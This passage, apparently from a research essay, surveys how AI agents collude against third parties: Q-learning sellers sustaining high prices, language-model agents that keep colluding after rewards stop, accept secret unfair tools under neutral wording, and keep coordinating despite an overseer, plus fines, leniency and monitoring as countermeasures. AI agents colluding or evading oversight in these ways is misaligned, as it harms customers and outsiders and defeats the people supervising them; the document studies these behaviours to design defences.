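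*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* also describes a way to combine evidence from many rounds while limiting the risk of a false alarm. The designer starts with a score of 1 and, after each round, multiplies it by how many times more likely that round's evidence would be if the agents were colluding than if they were honest. If they are honest, the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the designer keeps watching. If they are colluding and the evidence multiplies the score by 1.5 each round, it passes 100 after 12 rounds.

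The paper leaves large-scale tests of this method to future work. To apply it to payments, the designer would need a good model of what harmful and harmless functions each tend to pay. The function would also have to stay fixed while the designer gathered evidence, so auditing a LIO agent would require pausing its training or restarting the score after every update.

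## Whether agents barred from paying for harm reach it another way

A ban on payments that reward harm protects outsiders only if the payments were causing the harm. A sceptic can reply that agents collude in many ways without paying one another. The allies in the Gifting game used contracts, and partners in Liar's Bar used a private channel. Software that sets prices may need neither contracts nor a private channel. If A and B can reach the same result another way, C still loses, despite the designer's considerable effort to control payments.

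### High prices without payments

The best-known evidence involves Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent keeps a table with one estimate for each action in each situation. The estimate predicts the total reward that will follow, with later rewards discounted. After each round, the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation its action led to, α sets the size of the correction and γ is the discount factor. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the most the agent expects to earn from the new situation onward, so an action can score well because of what it leads to later.

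*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) describes simulations that Calvano and colleagues published in 2020. Two Q-learning sellers set prices for competing products, and each could see both prices from the previous round. The sellers had no way to communicate or pay each other. They usually settled on high prices that raised their profits roughly 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

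Retaliation can keep prices at that level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each seller earns 10 per round when both charge a high price. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 14 in that round, but the rival then starts a price war in which both earn 3 per round for two rounds before prices recover. The seller gains 4 from undercutting, then loses 7 in each round of the price war. With a discount factor of 0.9, those losses are worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.81 × 7, or about 12, so a seller that has learned this pattern keeps its price high. With a discount factor of 0.3, they are worth only about 2.7, and undercutting would be profitable.

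The customers are the third parties here, and a ban on side payments would have no effect because there are none. Something similar may happen in real markets. Sivachandran and Paleja cite research on German petrol stations, which found that margins rose in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing software.

### Learners that cannot collude this way

Not every learning algorithm sustains high prices. Nisan and Zerah ran two common no-regret algorithms in the same kind of market, and both converged to competitive prices. The no-regret property doesn't explain this on its own, because they also prove that some no-regret learners can hold prices arbitrarily high in a market where every customer must buy from one of two sellers.

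A stricter property, domination avoidance, does rule this out. An action is empirically dominated if some other single action would have earned strictly more in all but a small fraction of the rounds so far. A domination-avoiding learner almost never takes such an action. Many standard algorithms have this property, including all mean-based learners.

Suppose both sellers in a market learn this way. If a price of 20 always earns less than 19, whatever the rival charges, both soon abandon 20. Once neither charges 20, a price of 19 may always earn less than 18, and so on down. Nisan and Zerah prove that in any finite game, the learners together complete this process of elimination. In a standard model of two identical sellers, where the cheaper one gets more customers but not all of them, the remaining prices are close to the competitive price.

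The theorem doesn't cover Q-learners because they look ahead. A Q-learner may accept less now to avoid a price war later, whereas a domination-avoiding learner can't keep choosing an action that almost always earns less in the current round. Nisan and Zerah consider this the main limitation of their result, since sufficiently clever agents won't be domination-avoiding and will be able to collude.

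The theorem does not rule out harm through side payments, because a payment can change which action earns more. In the river game, B earns 2 by idling and 1 by blocking, so a domination-avoiding B almost never blocks. If A pays slightly more than 1 for blocking, B earns more from blocking in every round, so B blocks almost all the time. A designer who admitted only domination-avoiding learners would remove one route to harm but would still need a rule about payments.

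### Removing retaliation

Sivachandran and Paleja try to stop sellers that do look ahead from retaliating when a rival defects. Their method, CURB, measures how much a seller's behaviour depends on whether its rival has just defected. If a seller charges the high price 90% of the time after its rival cooperates and 20% of the time after a defection, the difference is 0.7. CURB subtracts a multiple of this difference from the seller's reward during training, so a seller that would retaliate gets less reward.

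For two players, a large enough penalty provably removes every collusive equilibrium that depends on punishment. This doesn't guarantee competitive prices, because both sellers might charge the high price regardless of what the other does. CURB therefore also trains the learners on invented experiences in which a seller cuts its price and nobody retaliates, which teaches them that undercutting is safe.

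In simulated price competition, combining a penalty with invented experiences cut collusion from 0.88 to 0.003, on a scale where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the invented experiences alone hardly changed it. The combination also worked with three sellers, at a higher penalty, and with neural networks instead of tables. But the designer must control how every seller trains, and the proof covers only two sellers.

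*Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can also sustain high prices without retaliating against each other, and that random starting estimates sometimes lock sellers into high prices. A test for retaliation would miss these cases. Some economists would not call them collusion, though customers pay the same price either way. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes the standard view that collusion requires a threat, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) warns against equating high algorithmic prices with collusion.

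*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) explains that courts in the United States treat tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement, as "not in itself unlawful". Agents barred from paying for harm may therefore still have ways to cause it that are legal and harder to see than payments.

### When language models keep colluding

Collusion between language-model agents can outlast the reward that started it, which raises a further doubt about the ban. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that each checked a different piece of code for bugs and then judged whether the other had done its check properly. Each agent was supposed to accept its partner's work only after reading the partner's complete test log. The logs were always too long for the 200-character channel between the agents, so following this rule meant rejecting the work every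 time. But each agent earned 10 points for a verdict that matched the true quality of the work, which usually favoured accepting.

An episode counted as collusive if both agents accepted. Cahyono saved each pair's history after its second collusive episode, then resumed it under different conditions. The study used 15 histories from each of three models and had 1,325 runs in total. The table shows the share of later episodes that were collusive.

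| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with an unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward continues, with a penalty and an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

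Pairs that had never received the reward didn't collude at all, so the reward was needed to start collusion but not to maintain it. The penalty of 10 points for each acceptance without the complete log had no significant effect when it came without an explanation. When a message named the violation, GPT-6-Luna colluded less in all 15 histories, but the other two models mostly kept colluding.

That penalty was a weak deterrent because it only cancelled the 10 points for an accurate acceptance. If a wrong verdict earned nothing, accepting sound work still earned at least as much as rejecting it.

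Replacing one agent didn't solve the problem while the reward continued. Collusion formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Once the reward had stopped, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the remaining agent still did in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. Repairing the channel to fit complete logs solved the problem at once, and agents that had been colluding then accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

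These results suggest that a designer who bans payments after a deal has formed may also need to clear the recipient's memory. However, they come from one game with a rule that nobody could satisfy, and Cahyono chose only pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes. The agents also didn't pay each other. They lost nothing by accepting unverified work after the reward stopped, whereas B gives up a point every time it blocks, which is a reason to expect B to stop sooner.

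### Rules that agents read

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* tested whether agents would refuse to harm outsiders without any enforcement. It offered twelve models a secret advantage, either a private channel or a set of hints for two partners, under six descriptions. When the offer called the advantage unfair to the other players, ten of the models accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused.

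The two models that had refused the tools accepted them under a neutral description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B took the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. The tools' effect on the other players hadn't changed, so the refusals depended on the wording of the offer.

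When the offer included a warning about ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to 16% or less. Three smaller models still accepted the channel 62% to 95% of the time, and adding a warning about disqualification or lost points lowered this to 33% to 51%. But a payer who wants C blocked has no reason to include a warning. It can ask B to "stand in the gateway" without mentioning C. A platform would have to add the warning itself or check how the payment affects C.

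A written prohibition may achieve little without enforcement. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which two firms, each run by a language model, chose how much of several goods to sell. They compared firms under no rules, firms whose instructions banned collusion, and firms subject to published sanctions that a separate program applied based on market evidence. Over 90 runs per condition, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 5.6% of runs with enforced sanctions. The written ban alone did not reliably reduce collusion.

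Agents' other instructions can also weaken enforcement. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, five sellers whose goods cost them $80 traded for 30 rounds with five buyers who valued the goods at $100. The competitive price was $90. In some sessions, an overseer read the sellers' messages, and the sellers knew they could lose their trading licences for colluding. If the overseer found strong evidence of collusion, the platform cut each later message to five characters.

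| Condition | Average price | Buyer's gain per trade |
|---|---|---|
| No overseer | $90.52 | $9.48 |
| Overseer | $86.24 | $13.76 |
| Pressure for profit, no overseer | $96.26 | $3.74 |
| Pressure for profit, with overseer | $96.16 | $3.84 |

The pressure was a message from the sellers' chief executive, who threatened to decommission any seller that failed to keep healthy margins. With that message, the overseer made almost no difference to the price. Some sellers also kept trying to coordinate after the restriction. Collusion may not explain all of the higher prices, since a seller under pressure might hold out for more on its own. The overseer judged only messages, so it could not have caught sellers that kept prices high without discussing them. The sellers were 2025 models, and newer ones might respond differently.

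### When the payment supplies the motive

Most of these agents gained directly from what they did. Sellers profit from high prices, and the code checkers earned points for accepting each other's work. B, however, loses a point by blocking C and gains nothing from it, so B has no reason to do it unless A provides one. The same is true of a losing bidder that takes money to bid zero. A defender of the ban can therefore accept all the evidence on price-fixing and still argue that the ban works where the recipient has no interest of its own in the harm, because removing the payment removes the motive.

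This reply depends on A having nothing else to offer. Suppose the river game repeats, and A leaves 1.5 of its apples for B after each round in which B blocks. B ends each round with 2.5 instead of 2, and A keeps 3.5, compared with about 3 if it paid for cleaning. A transfers the apples through ordinary moves in the game rather than a side payment, so the ban doesn't cover them.

Such a favour is less dependable than a payment, because A could wait until B has blocked and then keep the apples. That would gain A 1.5 once. If B stopped blocking as a result and A went back to paying for cleaning, A would lose 0.5 in every later round. A keeps its side of the deal only if

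0.5 · γ / (1 − γ) ≥ 1.5

which requires a discount factor of at least 0.75. A payer that cares less about the future would keep the apples, and B would learn to stop blocking. The ban is therefore likely to work best in short games, among learners that don't look ahead, and where agents have few favours to trade. A threat could replace the favour. In versions of Cleanup where players can freeze one another, A might freeze B whenever B refused to block.

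One result doesn't fit the defender's reply. When language-model agents in Cleanup froze their neighbours, the victims lost nearly all their apples, but the colluders' scores did not rise significantly. Agents can evidently harm outsiders without gaining much, and removing a payment would not stop that.

### How large the fine must be

A ban that leaves payments for cleaning legal has another advantage over a ban on all payments, which is that smaller fines can enforce it. Suppose the designer detects a payment for blocking 20% of the time and fines A an amount F. Ignoring the tiny margins needed to persuade B, A gets 4 from paying for blocking, 3 from paying for cleaning and 2 from paying nothing. A gives up blocking when the expected fine exceeds what it would lose by switching to its best legal alternative:

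0.2 · F > 4 − (best legal alternative)

If A may pay for cleaning, the alternative to paying for blocking is worth 3, and any fine above 5 is enough to deter A. If the designer bans all payments, the alternative is worth 2 and the fine must exceed 10. With a fine of 8, A would pay for cleaning under the selective ban but keep paying for blocking under the total ban, because paying for cleaning would then carry the same fine and earn A less.

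The calculation supports leaving a profitable legal option open, but it assumes both bans are equally easy to enforce. A platform can enforce a total ban just by detecting transfers, but to enforce the selective ban it must also judge their effect on C. If the total ban raised the chance of detection to 40%, a fine above 5 would be enough under that ban too, and the selective ban would lose its advantage.

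The designer might also fine some payments for cleaning by mistake. If it fined 5% of them, the fine would have to exceed 1 / (0.2 − 0.05), or about 6.7, for A to prefer cleaning to blocking. If the fine exceeded 20, A would stop paying for cleaning too, because its expected loss from mistaken fines would exceed the 1 point it gains.

The gap between the two bans also depends on how profitable the harm is. If blocking were worth 10 to A, the fine would have to exceed 30 under the selective ban and 35 under the total ban. In the game with the fence, A can get the same benefit without harming C, so any fine would be enough under the selective ban.

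The calculation assumes that A weighs average payoffs. A no-regret learner choosing what to pay for would learn to do this if the fines counted towards its payoff. The guarantee is weaker for domination-avoiding learners. With detection at 20%, paying for blocking still beats paying for cleaning in four rounds out of five, so blocking is never empirically dominated and the learner may keep choosing it. Smaller, more frequent fines would work better on such a learner than rare, heavy ones.

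### Tools from human cartels

Idowu and colleagues examine which of the methods governments use against cartels, such as fines, could work on software agents. A platform can deduct reward from an agent, take away abilities such as sending messages, or exclude it from valuable trades. It can also apply a penalty to several recent steps instead of only the last one, which would help when a payment arrives long after the harm.

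Leniency gives members of a cartel a reason to report it. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, received full immunity and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

A small leniency reward could be enough in the river game, because B makes almost nothing from the deal. Suppose the platform gives B a reward R for refusing A's offer and reporting it. To keep B's cooperation, A must then pay slightly more than 1 + R, which leaves A with just under 4 − R. Once R exceeds 1, A does better by paying for cleaning. If the rules banned all payments, R would have to exceed 2 to deter the deal.

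Rewards for reporting also give agents a reason to invent offenses. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent put down a deposit with each report and lose it if the platform judges the report false. Suppose the reward is 1.2 and the platform recognizes 80% of false reports. A false report then earns 1.2 a fifth of the time and loses the deposit otherwise, so a deposit above 0.3 makes lying unprofitable on average. Honest reporters would also lose their deposits if the platform misjudged their reports.

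Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the rewards. In the river game, the platform can prevent this by paying B only part of A's fine as a reward. A and B would then together lose money each time they staged an offense.

Leniency requires an agent that knows what it has done and can report it. A LIO recipient doesn't know what it has done and has no action for reporting it. Leniency suits language-model agents better because they can read an offer and describe it to the platform, but they won't report an offer they fail to recognize as harmful.

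Monitoring carries over most easily because software can record every payment, message and action. The main difficulty is interpreting the records, and a rule about payments makes this somewhat easier by specifying which transfers the designer should examine.

Platforms can also change the market itself. Sealed bids, delayed results and changing pseudonyms all make it harder for agents to see who has broken a deal, and so harder to retaliate. But A also needs to see what B has done in order to pay for it, so hiding B's actions would prevent payments for cleaning as well as for blocking. Widening the gateway so that B can't block it would be more precise. B then couldn't do that harm whatever A paid, much as repairing the channel removed the reason for collusion in Cahyono's experiment.

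### Who should pay the fine

In the simplest case, fining the recipient has the same effect as fining the payer. If B faces a 20% chance of a fine F for blocking, it will demand an extra 0.2 · F from A. A is then left with 4 − 0.2 · F, as if the designer had fined A, so the fine must again exceed 5. The designer could also split the fine between them.

This equivalence holds only if A can raise its payment to cover B's risk. If the platform capped payments at 1.5, A could offer B at most 0.5 more than B loses by blocking, so a fine above 2.5 would be enough to deter B. The cap would still let A pay to have the river cleaned.

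The case for fining the payer is stronger when recipients are simple learners. LIO's recipients can't refuse a payment, and they may be unable to know what their actions do to C. Fining B would teach it to avoid blocking, but only after it had blocked and been fined many times. A's incentive function singles out the harmful action, so a penalty on A acts on the source of the problem. When B is a language model that understood the offer and accepted it, fining both agents is easier to justify.

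Neither fine deters much if a user can replace a penalized agent with a slightly altered copy. Idowu and colleagues point out that copying or resetting an agent takes almost no effort, and that nobody has settled when a modified agent becomes a new one. Liu and colleagues' scheme partly avoids this problem by requiring a deposit from every agent that joins, which the system can take if the agent colludes. In the river game, a deposit of slightly more than 5 would cover the necessary fine, and a replacement agent would need its own deposit. Liu and colleagues report that their full scheme, tested in simulations and on physical machines, brought performance close to what the system achieved without collusion. They assume that the manager is honest and that agents collude only when they gain from it.

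If users fund the deposits, the loss falls on someone who can change the agent's design. This is clearly fair in Kolumbus and colleagues' model, where users choose the payments themselves. It is harder to defend when an agent learned to pay for harm without anyone intending it, and Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctions could unfairly punish organizations for behaviour they didn't program. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* proposes testing the pricing algorithm itself, which would hold firms responsible for the software they choose to use. The same approach would suit incentive functions, since users can query their own agent's function before letting the agent pay anyone.
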